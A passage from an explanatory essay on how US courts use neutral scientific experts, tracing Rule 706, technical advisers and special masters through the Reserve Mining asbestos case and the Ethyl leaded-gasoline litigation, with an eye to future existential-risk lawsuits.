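# Scientific expert panels in US courts: precedents from high-stakes disputes and their lessons for existential-risk cases

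## How American courts get their own scientific advice

In a US lawsuit, a scientific expert panel is a small group of neutral scientists, usually from different fields, who answer a scientific question central to the case. Sometimes a judge appoints the panel, and sometimes the two sides set it up by agreement. Most judges appoint no neutral experts, and those who do more often appoint a single scientist than a panel. Neutral experts have worked on disputes over asbestos in drinking water, silicone breast implants and patents. A newer kind of lawsuit alleges an existential risk, which is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future. Plaintiffs have made that claim about a particle collider, and extinction risk has begun to come up in cases about artificial intelligence. Judges in these cases lack scientific training, as they do in other scientific disputes,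 and they also have no past instance of the harm to study.

In the American adversary system, the parties rather than the judge gather the facts, choose the witnesses and make the arguments. Each side chooses and pays its own expert witnesses, called party experts, and naturally looks for ones whose opinions help it. *Judges Cooperating with Scientists* (Hess, 2001) discusses the "battle of the experts" that often follows, in which the two sides present irreconcilable scientific evidence. Judge Learned Hand complained about this in 1901, arguing that laypeople who need an expert because they lack technical knowledge cannot tell which of two experts is right.

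Defenders of the system, as Hess fairly reports, argue that parties who want to win will investigate harder than an official with no stake in the result, and that a judge who investigates may settle on an answer too early. But this argument assumes that the two sides have roughly equal money and skill, which is often false.

### The judge as gatekeeper

Judges must screen scientific testimony before a jury hears it. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering an expert must convince the judge that, more likely than not, the expert's specialized knowledge will help the judge or jury, the testimony rests on sufficient facts or data, reliable principles and methods produced it, and the opinion reliably applies those methods to the facts of the case. Lawyers call the judge's duty to exclude testimony that fails this test gatekeeping. The Supreme Court established it in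 *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993). The justices thought the adversary system could cope with most scientific issues, but they reminded trial judges that they may appoint their own experts.

Gatekeeping can end a case before a jury hears it. *Court-Appointed Experts*, Cecil and Willging's chapter in the federal judges' manual on scientific evidence, describes an example from three years before *Daubert*. In *Renaud v. Martin Marietta*, residents sued a nearby manufacturer over contaminated drinking water. Their experts estimated eleven years of exposure from one measurement, made at one place two years after the last alleged exposure. The judge appointed a specialist in geochemistry and hydrology and asked her only whether scientists would accept an estimate built on a single data point, not whether the water had made anyone ill. She called it unsound scientific practice. The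 judge excluded the estimate and ruled for the manufacturer without a trial because the residents had no other evidence of exposure.

For years many federal judges applied Rule 702 more loosely than its drafters intended. They admitted expert testimony based on thin data, or on a sound method stretched too far, and left the jury to decide how much weight to give it. *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (2024), by the reporter of the committee that drafts the evidence rules, traces some of this to the way the rule was written. The more-likely-than-not standard already applied, but readers had to find it in a long committee note or a footnote in *Daubert*. *Daubert* also contained language that supported both strict and lenient approaches, so a lenient judge could quote the passage in which the justices recommended cross-examination as the remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence.

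After six years of work, the committee wrote the standard into the rule, effective December 1, 2023. It also reworded the fourth requirement so that judges would ask whether an expert's opinion goes further than the method allows. The reporter had drafted an express ban on overstatement, but the Justice Department opposed it, and some committee members foresaw endless disputes over words like "definitely". The milder wording still matters for anyone who wants to testify about a catastrophe that has never happened, because the judge will check whether the method supports the expert's level of confidence.

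In a separate opinion in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that judges must make "subtle and sophisticated determinations about scientific methodology" even though they are not scientists (quoted in Hess). He urged them to seek neutral help and to work with scientists to find it. At least one trial judge cited Breyer's opinion the following year when appointing an adviser.

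### Three powers of appointment

**Rule 706 experts.** Rule 706 of the Federal Rules of Evidence is designed to let judges appoint neutral expert witnesses. A judge may act alone or at a party's request, and may order the parties to show why the court should not appoint an expert. The judge may invite nominations and may appoint anyone who consents, whether or not the parties agree on the choice. The expert must tell the parties of any findings. Any party may then depose the expert (ask questions under oath before trial), call the expert to testify, and cross-examine. The judge may tell the jury that the court appointed the expert, and the parties may still call their own experts. In most civil cases the parties pay, in shares the judge sets. Public money covers only criminal cases and suits over compensation for property that the government takes.

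*Rule 706* dates from 1975. It extended to civil cases a scheme that had been available in federal criminal courts since 1946. It did not provide public funding for civil cases, which the federal judiciary's governing conference had considered and rejected in 1953. The drafters explained in their note to the rule that parties went "shopping for experts", some experts would say what they were paid to say, and many respected scientists and doctors preferred to avoid lawsuits. They also recorded the main objection, that a court's expert may acquire an unearned "aura of infallibility". They expected the mere possibility of an appointment to have a "sobering effect" on the parties' witnesses. The rule does not limit a judge to one expert, and a federal judge later used it to create a science panel on silicone breast implants.

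**Technical advisers.** A technical adviser helps the judge understand the evidence and normally does not testify. No federal rule covers the appointment, so judges make it under their inherent power, the authority courts need to do their work. The usual precedent is *Ex parte Peterson* (1920), in which the Supreme Court approved the appointment of an auditor to identify which claims the parties really disputed and give an opinion on them. The Court held that courts may provide themselves with "appropriate instruments required for the performance of their duties".

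The leading modern case is *Reilly v. United States* (1988). The trial judge had to calculate damages for an infant injured by medical malpractice, and he enlisted an economist to assist him. The government conceded that judges have the power to appoint an adviser. The federal appeals court agreed, but said such appointments should be "hen's teeth rare", a last or near-to-last resort for problems far beyond a judge's usual work. It added that an adviser may not contribute evidence or take over the judging.

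The arrangement's privacy is convenient for the judge, but critics object to it. The judge may talk to the adviser *ex parte* (without the parties present), and the parties have no right to cross-examine the adviser, so only the judge tests what the adviser says. Hess also objects on constitutional grounds that Article III gives federal judicial power to judges with life tenure and protected salaries, and that a judge who relies too heavily on an adviser gives some of that power to someone who has neither. Hess thinks an adviser goes too far by briefing the judge on the law or independently looking for facts. His proposed remedies include a new rule for advisers modeled on Rule 706.

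In practice the distinction is unclear, even for experts whose work the parties can see. In *Computer Associates v. Altai*, a software copyright case in the early 1990s, both sides agreed to let the court appoint a computer scientist from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He explained the programs, but he also criticized the existing legal test for copying and proposed another, which the judge adopted. The losing side objected that the judge had relied on him too much. Cecil and Willging recount that the appeals court found his role proper because the judge had made the final decision.

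**Special masters.** A special master carries out a defined task for the court, often one that a judge would otherwise do. Rule 53 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a court to appoint a master in three situations: the parties consent to the master's duties; the court has pretrial or post-trial work that no available judge can handle effectively and in time; or, in a trial without a jury, an exceptional condition or a difficult financial calculation justifies having a master hear evidence and recommend findings of fact. Masters originally helped chancery courts with evidence and accounts. The Federal Judicial Center, the research and education agency of the federal courts, counts them among the ways judges have tried to deal with science and technology.

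A master works much as a judge does, so the conflict-of-interest rules for judges apply. Before the appointment, the parties get notice and a chance to be heard, and they may suggest candidates. The master can hold hearings and compel evidence, and then files a report. If a party objects to a factual finding, the judge decides the point afresh, unless the parties have agreed to a narrower review. The master is paid by one or more parties or from a fund that the court controls. When dividing the bill, the judge considers what each party can afford and whether one of them did more than the others to make a master necessary.

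| | Rule 706 expert | Technical adviser | Special master |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses? | The judge; parties may nominate or agree on someone | The judge; no federal rule guarantees the parties a say | The judge, after hearing the parties |
| Who pays? | In most civil cases the parties, in shares the judge sets | No federal rule settles it | One or more parties, or a fund the court controls |
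| Does the expert testify? | Yes, if the judge or a party calls the expert | Normally no | Normally no; the master files a report |
| Can the parties question the expert? | Yes, in a deposition and in cross-examination | Normally no | They object to the report, and the judge rules on the objections |

Judges do not always keep the categories distinct, and the label can determine whether the parties may question the expert. In *Renaud*, the residents complained that they never got to depose the scientist whose report had lost them the case. The appeals court answered that they had no right to, because she had been closer to a technical adviser than to a Rule 706 witness. Other judges have appointed accountants under Rule 706 to do a master's work so that the parties could cross-examine them.

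### How often judges have used Rule 706

In January 1988 the Federal Judicial Center mailed a one-page questionnaire to all 537 active federal trial judges, and 431 replied. *Court-Appointed Experts* (Cecil and Willging, 1993), the full report on the project, says that 86 of those judges, or 20 percent, had ever appointed an expert under Rule 706. Of the 86, 45 had done so only once. One judge had done so more than twenty times, routinely in asbestos cases where the doctors flatly contradicted each other. From the ranges that judges ticked, Cecil and Willging estimated about 225 appointments in all. A computer search at the time found only 58 published cases that mentioned the rule, so published opinions made the practice look much rarer than it was. The survey figures leave out advisers and masters whom judges appointed under other powers.

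The researchers then interviewed 68 of the judges who had made appointments. Most of the experts were doctors in injury cases, engineers in patent and trade secret cases, or accountants in commercial ones. The others included a botanist, an expert on prisons and a theologian who testified on whether "secular humanism" has a basis in religion. Only five of the cases the judges described were injury claims over toxic chemical products, the category closest to the cases with famous science panels.

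One case comes closer than the others to a dispute about catastrophe. Opponents of a planned school for children with multiple handicaps said that the site lay on a seismic fault. The judge thought that the distinguished experts on both sides had become advocates. He could have ruled that the plaintiffs had failed to prove their claim, but the defendants had denied them access to the kind of testing that might have proved it, and he did not want to settle a question of children's safety on that basis. He reopened the case after the trial and appointed an expert, who recommended specific tests. The tests ruled out the danger, and the judge let construction go ahead. This approach worked because the ground could be tested, but there may be no comparable test for a claim about a technology that does not yet exist.

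In their chapter for the judges' manual, Cecil and Willging report that 63 of 65 judges who had used the rule were pleased with their expert's services. That figure deserves some caution because the judges had mostly picked the experts themselves, often through personal and professional contacts, and the interviewers did not ask the losing parties. The judges also said that the appointed expert's view strongly influenced the result, and one who distrusted the practice said, "To appoint an expert is to decide the case."

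Four out of five judges had never appointed an expert, even though 87 percent of those who answered the question thought that a court's expert could help in at least some cases. When Cecil and Willging asked 81 judges why appointments were so rare, 50 said that they regarded one as an extraordinary step for which suitable cases seldom arose. Thirty-nine cited respect for the adversary system. ("If a lawyer fails to explain the basis for a case, that's his problem," said one.) Far fewer mentioned practical obstacles: 14 cited the difficulty of finding a neutral expert, 14 the problem of payment, 13 the fact that judges often learn too late that they need help, and 11 unfamiliarity with the procedure. Payment was the biggest problem when one side had no money, and that side was also the least likely to have its own expert.

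The interviews give some support to the drafters' guess about a sobering effect. Of the judges who had appointed an expert once, about a third said they had also threatened an appointment to push a case toward settlement. One said he would "huff and puff" about an independent expert when the two sides' witnesses agreed on almost nothing. The survey could not capture cases where the threat worked and the judge never appointed anyone.

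These figures are dated because the questionnaire went out more than five years before *Daubert*, when judges had a weaker duty to screen scientific testimony and so less reason to want help with it. More recent writing suggests that appointments remain unusual but gives no figures. An undated chapter on bankruptcy practice, *Chapter 5 Court-Appointed Experts Under Fed. R. Evid. 706*, repeats the standard treatises' remark that federal courts are reluctant to appoint experts, though it also reports growing use in bankruptcy cases. *The Neutral Voice* (Bolmer, 2026), an article in a magazine for judges, still treats the court's expert as a specialized aid for complex litigation.

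### The kinds of case in which the question comes up

Many of the large scientific disputes reach federal court as multidistrict litigation, or MDL. A 1968 statute lets a judicial panel transfer similar cases from around the country to one judge for the stages before trial (Advisory Committee on Civil Rules, 2024). *Federal Rules Break New Ground With MDL-Specific Guidance*, from the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon, reports that MDLs now make up more than half of all federal civil cases. Where the cases concern a drug or a chemical, thousands of claims may depend on general causation, meaning whether the substance can cause the disease at all, rather than whether it caused one person's disease. This question suits a neutral expert because one answer serves every claim and the cost is spread across all of them.

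Rule 16.1, in force since December 1, 2025, may also help MDL judges see in time that they need an expert. It encourages the judge to hold an early management conference. Bloomberg Law's *Rule on Multidistrict Litigation's First Steps Goes Into Effect* says the parties should report beforehand on the main factual and legal issues they expect, and the committee's 2024 draft put the possible use of a master on the agenda. This could help with the problem raised by the 13 judges who said the need for an expert tends to surface too late, although nothing obliges a judge to act on the reports.

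A plaintiff who fears an irreversible harm will usually want a preliminary injunction, a court order that stops or compels conduct before the court has finally decided the case. Cecil and Willging estimated that appointing an expert could take weeks or even months, and the harm may come sooner. But a judge normally decides a request for an injunction without a jury, and judges sitting alone can pause a hearing while they look for an expert. In the survey, judges made 22 appointments just before or during trial, and 21 of those were in cases without a jury.

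In disputes over regulation, courts appoint experts mainly when they have to find the facts themselves, as when a government sues a company over pollution and the judge must hear witnesses and determine what the pollution does to people. When a company or a citizens' group challenges an agency's rule, as happened with leaded gasoline, the court reviews the record that the agency compiled.

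## Asbestos fibers in Lake Superior: court-appointed experts in Reserve Mining, 1972–1976

In the lawsuit over Reserve Mining's waste, a federal judge appointed several neutral scientists to help him decide whether the company's iron ore plant was endangering people around Lake Superior. They could not tell him whether anyone would fall ill. Asbestos cancers usually appear twenty years or more after exposure begins, and the plant had opened in 1955, so illnesses that might have proved the claim were unlikely to have appeared by the time of the trial. The courts still had to decide what to order, which makes the case relevant to later claims about harms that have not happened yet.

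### The dispute

Reserve Mining Company, owned by Armco Steel and Republic Steel, mined a low-grade iron ore called taconite in northern Minnesota. At its plant in Silver Bay, on Lake Superior's north shore, it crushed the ore, pulled out the iron with magnets and flushed the rest into the lake, about 67,000 tons a day. Minnesota had permitted this in 1947 on the company's theory that the heavy slurry would sink into a trough 900 feet deep and stay there. The federal government sued in February 1972, and three states and several environmental groups later joined as plaintiffs. *Reserve Mining Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1975), the main opinion from the Eighth Circuit, the region's federal appeals court, sets out this history and most of the scientific evidence.

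For sixteen months this was an ordinary pollution case. It became a public health case on June 8, 1973, when the plaintiffs argued that the ore contained mineral fibers much like amosite, a form of asbestos, and that the plant was releasing them into the air of Silver Bay and the drinking water of Duluth, some 50 miles down the shore. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the finding about Duluth's water on June 14, according to EBSCO. Families lined up at fire stations for bottled water, according to MinnPost's *EPA scientist's work could improve mine safety* (2015), and the city rushed to build a filtration plant.

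Doctors already knew that asbestos dust killed workers. Irving Selikoff of the Mount Sinai School of Medicine, the plaintiffs' main medical witness, had found that groups of asbestos workers had five to eight times the expected number of deaths from lung cancer and two to three times the expected number from gastrointestinal cancer. But people in Silver Bay breathed far fewer fibers than those workers had, and people in Duluth mostly swallowed the fibers. Reserve denied that the mineral in its waste was asbestos and said the waste mostly settled on the lake bottom.

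Judge Miles Lord heard the case for 139 days over nine months, with more than 100 witnesses and more than 1,600 exhibits. He later said the trial had cost the two sides millions of dollars, and that no private individual could have afforded to repeat it.

Rule 706 did not yet exist, so Lord had no federal rule to follow when appointing experts in a civil case. His principal expert was Arnold Brown, head of pathology at the Mayo Clinic, who took on the whole health question. Brown attended many of the sessions on health, read the testimony of all the health witnesses and told the court that he paid no attention to anything else in the case. The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Company v. United States* (1974) describes him as both a technical adviser and an impartial witness. William Taylor, a Mayo Clinic statistician, analyzed the fiber counts. Frederick Pooley, a Cardiff specialist in identifying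 asbestos fibers, explained the results of a study of human tissue. Selikoff himself vouched for Pooley's competence, and this endorsement was useful later when the plaintiffs disliked the result.

### Counting fibers

Lord's opinions for the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *United States v. Reserve Mining Company* (1974), describe how the court ran its own measurements. Each side named laboratories to count the fibers, and a court witness from the Mayo Clinic collected the samples. This let the court compare the laboratories' results with one another and with the claims of the parties' experts. The comparison was the most useful part of the exercise, because it showed that counts of the same sample could differ from the average by a factor of ten. Brown put the error at about ninefold in either direction and said he would take the counts as showing that fibers were present,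 but not how many.

Taylor averaged the counts from air samples at five sites in Silver Bay and found 0.0626 fibers per cubic centimeter. The excess over St. Paul, the comparison city, was statistically significant for the five sites combined, but not for two of them individually. The average was about one-eightieth of the legal workplace limit of five fibers per cubic centimeter. Taylor warned that a few days of sampling could not represent a whole year. There were only four sampling periods, and two of them fell during or just after rain or snow, when the air would have been unusually clean. His result established that the plant was adding fibers to the town's air, but he could conclude very little from it about the dose residents received.

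In 1974 the appeals court mistakenly applied the full ninefold margin of error for a single count to Taylor's average of several readings. In 1975 it accepted that such an average has a smaller margin.

### The tissue study

All the population studies linking asbestos to disease were of people who had inhaled it. If swallowed fibers passed through the body, the water was presumably harmless. Lord's experts therefore designed a study to find out whether fibers stayed in the body. They used electron microscopes to examine tissue from recently deceased Duluth residents who had drunk the city's water for at least fifteen years, roughly the period since the plant had opened. They compared this with tissue from deceased residents of Houston, where the water contained no asbestos fibers.

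Pooley reported that the Duluth tissue was virtually free of fibers that could have come from the plant. Lord's opinion lists seven fibers that contamination could not explain. Three were amosite, two from Duluth and one from Houston. The other four, all from Duluth, were tremolite, which was also present in Reserve's waste.

Before the results came in, Selikoff called the study's design sound and testified that if the tissue held no appreciable quantity of asbestos, he would give a professional opinion that the population had so far been in no danger, whatever the water samples showed. He acknowledged that fibers would be hard to find, but thought the researchers should find some. When they found almost none, the plaintiffs argued that the researchers had examined too little tissue for the result to count.

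Lord agreed with them. He wrote that all the tissue under the microscopes might have covered the blunt end of a straight pin. The researchers had taken it from the liver and the digestive tract, where they expected to find swallowed fibers. Earlier investigators had found fibers in the lungs of heavily exposed workers. Nobody had previously looked for fibers in people with only environmental exposure, so there was no way to know what level was dangerous.

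The appeals judges pointed out that the small sample had not seemed decisive to Selikoff beforehand. That is a fair criticism of the plaintiffs, but the sample was still small. Brown interpreted the study more carefully than either side did. He would have preferred many more sections and accepted that fibers might be there, but he had to assume they were not until he saw them. He concluded from the study that there was no emergency, "and that's about as far as I can go."

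### How much did a Duluth resident swallow?

The plaintiffs had no direct evidence that drinking the fibers caused harm, so they tried to show that Duluth residents swallowed about as many as asbestos workers did. Workers cough up and swallow part of the dust they inhale, and some doctors blamed this for the workers' higher rate of gastrointestinal cancer. William Nicholson, a colleague of Selikoff's, did the calculation. MPR's *Dr. William Nicholson testifies in Reserve Mining trial* (1973) described him as the government's fourteenth witness and the first to deal specifically with asbestos and health.

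For the worker, Nicholson multiplied a typical workplace fiber level by the air a person inhales in four years, then reduced the total to the share that the worker would swallow. For the resident, he assumed 25 million fibers per liter of water and two liters a day for 18 years:

25 million × 2 × 365 × 18 ≈ 330 billion fibers

He put this at about two-thirds of the worker's four-year intake, implying that the worker swallowed roughly 490 billion fibers. But the seven laboratories in the court's study had found an average of only 12.5 million fibers per liter in Duluth's water, half the concentration he used, which would reduce his estimate to about one-third of the worker's intake. The counts also covered all amphiboles, the mineral family that includes amosite. A Reserve witness testified that only 13 to 34 percent of the amphibole fibers in water samples from the area had roughly the chemistry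 of amosite.

| Assumption about Duluth's water | Fibers swallowed in 18 years | Compared with the worker's four years |
|---|---|---|
| 25 million per liter (Nicholson) | about 330 billion | two-thirds |
| 12.5 million per liter (average in the court's study) | about 164 billion | one-third |
| 12.5 million per liter, counting only fibers like amosite | about 21 to 56 billion | 4 to 11 percent |

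The lower figures may not be right either. The court's samples came from a single day in late August, when, according to Lord, the discharge least affected the water down the shore. He thought the level might exceed 100 million fibers per liter in spring and fall, which would make 25 million a defensible average for the year. No one knew whether fibers unlike amosite were safer. Paul Gross, a pathologist who testified for Reserve, made a similar calculation with different assumptions. He concluded that residents would have to drink water with several hundred million fibers per liter for 60 years to match a worker's exposure. Lord gave this testimony little weight because he doubted Gross's impartiality.

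When the inputs are this uncertain, the answer depends mostly on who chooses them, and a neutral expert was most useful here. Brown said that even if Nicholson's calculation was right, he would conclude only that the risk was more than negligible, and he offered no competing number.

The same arithmetic shows how much the tissue study could have missed. Lord put the tissue examined at one two-billionth of a person's body weight. If a resident had swallowed 164 billion fibers and kept one in a hundred, spread evenly through the body, a sample of that size would contain less than one fiber on average. Looking where fibers were likely to collect would improve the odds of finding some, but a resident could have retained a billion of them without the examiners finding any.

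### Brown's two answers

Lord asked Brown in court to explain the difference between scientific proof and medical proof. Brown replied that scientists accept cause and effect only when a result passes a statistical test at a conventional threshold, such as the .05 and .01 that Taylor had used. By that standard, he could not conclude from the evidence either that the water was a public health hazard or that it was not. He could not predict that cancer would increase in Duluth or Silver Bay, and he saw no sign that it had increased already.

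As a physician, however, he said the fibers should not be in the drinking water or the air. He was convinced that asbestos caused cancer in people. He did not think the shortness of Reserve's fibers made them safer, since the animal experiments on fiber length had mostly failed to measure the fibers properly. There was presumably some safe level, but neither he nor anyone else knew what it was. He said a doctor in that position should err "on the side of what is best for the greatest number."

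Brown's testimony was consistent because he was answering two separate questions, whether cancers would follow and whether people should go on being exposed while the answer to the first was unknown. His answer to the second depended on his medical knowledge and on a judgment that needless cleanup would be a smaller mistake than needless cancer. He made that judgment as a doctor would, without considering the jobs in Silver Bay, which were outside his assignment.

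Neither answer addressed the usual question in a civil case, which is whether a claim is more likely true than not. Lord took the scientific standard to mean 95 or 99 percent certainty that one thing causes another, a common misreading. A threshold of .05 means that if there were no real effect, chance would produce a result strong enough to pass no more than one time in twenty. Failing such a test does not make an effect unlikely, especially when the data are as poor as they were here. A court therefore needs to know whether an expert who calls a danger scientifically unproven thinks it improbable or, like Brown, does not know how likely it is.

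### Two rulings from the same testimony

On April 20, 1974, Lord ordered Reserve to stop its discharges immediately, which closed the plant. He found that they substantially endangered the people who breathed the air and drank the water. He also thought the company had left him no milder option. For months it had told him that dumping on land was unworkable and that the only alternative was to pipe the waste deeper into the lake. Lord then learned that the parent companies had drawn up plans for land disposal, and that one of them, Armco, had long since dismissed the deep pipe as infeasible. Near the end of the trial, Armco's chairman, C. William Verity, offered to build a disposal system on land if the government helped pay. MinnPost's *Hard-fought United States vs. Reserve Mining changed environmentalism* (2013) describes Lord's anger at the offer.

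The shutdown lasted about two days. Three appeals judges were attending a conference in Springfield, Missouri, and heard the company's request to suspend the order there on the evening of April 22. Time's *Pollution* places the hearing at a restaurant table. The judges granted the suspension that night and, after a full hearing in St. Louis, extended it on June 4 for another 70 days.

To get a stay, Reserve had to show that it was likely to win its appeal, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable injury, and that a stay would not substantially harm others or the public interest. The judges decided that the health question should control the outcome and relied heavily on Lord's own experts. Brown had said he could not predict any illness. The fiber levels were low but unmeasured, the safe level was unknown, and the tissue study weighed against the claim. The judges also quoted Brown's medical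 concern but treated it only as a concern. They wrote that "unknowns may not be substituted for proof" of a demonstrable hazard, and that Lord had made a legislative policy choice by resolving every doubt in favor of safety.

Environmental Law Reporter (1974), commenting on the stay, described how environmentalists would have handled the doubt. They argued that once plaintiffs make an initial showing of a serious danger to public health, the company should have to prove its activity safe, because it has the best access to the information. This rule helps when a company withholds what it knows, as Reserve did about its disposal plans, but it helps less when nobody could supply the missing medical knowledge.

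Minnesota asked the Supreme Court in July to lift the stay, and the justices refused. After the appeals court renewed the stay in August, Minnesota and the federal government both asked the justices to lift it. They refused again, but four of them said the applicants could return if the appeals court had not ruled by the end of January 1975 (U.S. Supreme Court, *Minnesota v. Reserve Min. Co*, 1974).

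On March 14, 1975, five appeals judges, including all three who had granted the stay, unanimously held that the discharges endangered public health and had to stop. Judge Bright, who wrote both opinions, this time quoted Brown's statements as a physician at length and found it significant that an impartial witness considered the plaintiffs' hypothesis reasonable. The judges said they stood by their earlier view of the evidence, but the legal question had changed. In 1974 they had asked whether the danger was proven and serious enough to close the plant immediately, and Brown's answer as a scientist counted against that. The 1975 ruling also considered whether there was any risk that justified a less drastic order, and Brown's answer as a physician was enough to establish one.

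The two decisions differed less in practice than in wording. Both kept the plant open while Reserve looked for somewhere else to put its waste. The 1974 stay already required Reserve to plan promptly to end the dumping, because the judges expected the company to lose on the ordinary pollution claims.

### Weighing probability against consequences

The Eighth Circuit reasoned in 1975 that a court that cannot be certain of harm has to consider both how probable it is and how bad it would be. The judges said the evidence had not shown harm to be more likely than not. They considered the probability of harm from the water low, because the claim rested on a theory about why asbestos workers developed gastrointestinal cancer. The case for harm from the air was stronger, since inhaled asbestos was known to cause disease. The consequences of drinking the water would be serious if the theory proved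 true, and about 200,000 people got their water from the lake.

That justified an order to remove the hazard, but not an immediate shutdown. Reserve employed about 3,000 people at Silver Bay and supplied around 12 percent of the country's iron ore production. The steelworkers' union argued that long unemployment might damage families' health more certainly than the water would, and the judges found this fairly persuasive. Reserve had also told them it was now willing to spend $243 million on land disposal and cleaner air. The judges weighed unpredictable health effects against the clearly predictable economic and social damage of a closure, and concluded that Lord had abused his discretion by closing the plant at once. The tissue study mattered most on this question. The judges agreed with Lord that it did not show the water was safe, but they thought it weighed heavily against finding an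 emergency.

Lord had made the best argument on the other side, writing that waiting for proof meant waiting until the discharge had killed a statistically significant number of people. Because the cancers take decades to appear, a wrong guess would harm people exposed during the delay long after the dumping had stopped. The appeals judges accepted that the risk gave the case some urgency, but they never estimated how many cancers a few more years might cause. Without numbers for the probability or the harm, they could not literally multiply the two. They relied on judgment, and another court could have used the same method to order a faster or slower cleanup.

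The order they wrote had several parts:

- Reserve would get a reasonable time to move its waste onto land. The judges suggested that Minnesota should decide on a site within about a year of the final appeal, and if the two sides could not agree, the company would have one more year to close down.
- Reserve had to begin reducing its air emissions immediately. Because nobody knew a safe level, the judges said that bringing the fiber count down to that of a city such as St. Paul would be sufficient.
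- They suggested that Lord ask Brown and Selikoff's group to report new medical findings, and either side could seek a different timetable if the science changed.

The last of these is a sensible way to handle an uncertain risk because it lets the court update a neutral expert's one-time opinion. It also assumes that the danger will develop slowly enough for someone to notice and return to court.

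The decision is a narrow precedent for acting on unproven harm. The judges relied on specific statutes and regulations, and did not claim a general power to stop anything that might be dangerous. The federal water pollution statute covered discharges "endangering" health, which they read to include potential harm, borrowing from a dissent in *Ethyl v. EPA*, a parallel case about leaded gasoline. Minnesota's own standards covered pollution that was "potentially" harmful. Reserve was also breaking rules that required no finding about cancer, including state requirements for air filters and permits. The judges rejected the claim that the air pollution was a nuisance under federal common law and declined to rely on that doctrine for the water, so a plaintiff without a similar statute would have a harder time.

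It also helped that years of studies of sick workers had shown that asbestos causes cancer in humans, and that a remedy was available, though expensive. Someone alleging a completely new kind of danger could use the court's reasoning about probability and consequences, but would have no evidence like Selikoff's studies of insulation workers to show that the harm can happen at all.

### Lord's removal and the end of the dumping

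The day after the ruling, before the case had formally returned to him, Lord called a hearing and issued orders and suggestions to the parties, the governor and members of Congress. At the hearing, he and some of the plaintiffs' lawyers suggested that Reserve might now go on dumping for seven to ten years. The appeals court declared all of it void, told Lord to respect its decision, and said it had authorized no unnecessary delay.

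The final dispute between Lord and the Eighth Circuit was over clean water. In November 1975 Lord held hearings on Minnesota's request that the Army Corps of Engineers be made to keep supplying filtered water to the lakeshore towns. The Eighth Circuit's *Reserve Mining Co. v. Lord* (1976) traces the request for his removal to those hearings. Six appeals judges heard the matter in December and let Lord make a statement. On January 6, 1976, they took him off the case for bias and for deliberately disregarding their earlier ruling, according to the digest in Environmental Law Reporter's *Reserve Mining Company v. Lord* (1976). They also directed the Corps to supply safe water. The appeals court had treated the testimony of Lord's experts as impartial throughout, and his removal was not a judgment on them, so a judge can evidently lose a higher court's confidence even after finding good neutral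 scientists.

In May 1976 the trial court ordered the companies to pay penalties, litigation expenses and the cost of temporarily purifying the towns' water, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Reserve Mining Co* (1976). Reserve kept discharging waste into the lake until 1980, when it began sending it to an inland pond, about five years after the appeals court's decision and six after Lord's shutdown order.

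The air standard was still in force decades after the company stopped dumping. It required fiber levels near the plant to be no higher than St. Paul's. In 2007 the plant's later owner, Northshore Mining, was trying to reopen the case. MPR News' *Company seeks to reopen 1970s Reserve Mining case* (2007) reported that levels near the plant were at their lowest in 30 years, but the company was out of compliance because St. Paul's air had become cleaner too. The judges had chosen a comparison city because nobody knew a safe level, and scientists were still looking for one in 2007, according to MPR News' *Scientists seek a safe level for taconite fibers* (2007).

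Later research on miners has not settled the original question either. MinnPost reported in 2015 that taconite workers had developed mesothelioma, a cancer closely associated with asbestos, at about twice the expected rate. The Star Tribune reported that University of Minnesota scientists could not rule out commercial asbestos, which the mines had once used, as a cause. Those findings concern people who breathed dust at work, so they are little help in judging whether drinking Duluth's water made anyone ill.

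## Leaded gasoline and after: courts reviewing an agency's science

Judge Lord had to work out for himself what Reserve's fibers might do to people, because no agency had settled the question. By the time the dispute over leaded gasoline reached the courts, EPA had collected the studies, heard the objections and reached a conclusion, so the judges only had to decide whether the agency had acted lawfully on that evidence. They still split 5 to 4, and two judges who voted the same way disagreed about whether judges should try to understand such evidence at all.

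### The lead rule and the words "will endanger"

Refiners added lead to gasoline to stop engines from knocking. The Clean Air Act of 1970 let EPA restrict any fuel additive whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". A sponsor assured the House that this clause would for the first time let the government order the removal of lead from gasoline, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Voids EPA Plan to Lower Lead Content of Gasoline*. EPA gave notice of its plans in January 1971, a few weeks after its creation, and issued the final rule in late 1973. Refineries had to cut the average lead content of their gasoline in steps, from 1.7 grams per gallon in 1975 to 0.5 grams in 1979.

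EPA had no study showing that exhaust from leaded gasoline alone had made people ill. Instead, it treated a blood lead level above 40 micrograms per 100 grams as a sign of danger and found that some adults and a great many children exceeded it. It also concluded that, although people absorbed lead from food, water and paint as well as from the air, exhaust supplied a significant share, partly through dust that children swallowed. Ethyl Corporation, which made lead additives, and other companies sued, arguing that the statute required proof of actual harm from exhaust.

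On January 28, 1975, a three-judge panel of the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, sided with the companies and overturned the rule as arbitrary and capricious, according to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975). The phrase comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs most lawsuits against federal agencies. Under this standard, a court checks whether the agency considered the important aspects of the problem, had evidence for its decision and explained how the evidence led to the decision. The court may not overturn a decision just because it would have decided differently.

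Judge Malcolm Wilkey, writing for the panel, reviewed the studies and found the case against exhaust too speculative. Judge J. Skelly Wright dissented, and the Eighth Circuit used his reading of "endanger" in Reserve Mining on March 14. Three days later the full D.C. Circuit vacated the panel's decision and agreed to rehear the case, as Environmental Law Reporter records.

Wright wrote for the majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*, which upheld the rule on March 19, 1976. He held that a person can be in danger without ever being hurt, so "will endanger" covered a significant risk of harm. Like the Eighth Circuit, he thought that the probability of a harm had to be weighed together with its severity. He held that EPA could rely on the "inconclusive but suggestive results of numerous studies" instead of the one decisive study the companies wanted.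 He wrote that judges "will not demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" where a statute is meant to prevent harm and the evidence is at the frontier of knowledge.

Wilkey, now in dissent, thought the only convincing proof of a potential harm was harm that had already happened. His test has the advantage of stopping an agency from regulating on suspicion alone, but it would also stop an agency from acting against any unprecedented danger. For lead, it would have meant waiting for provable injuries in children.

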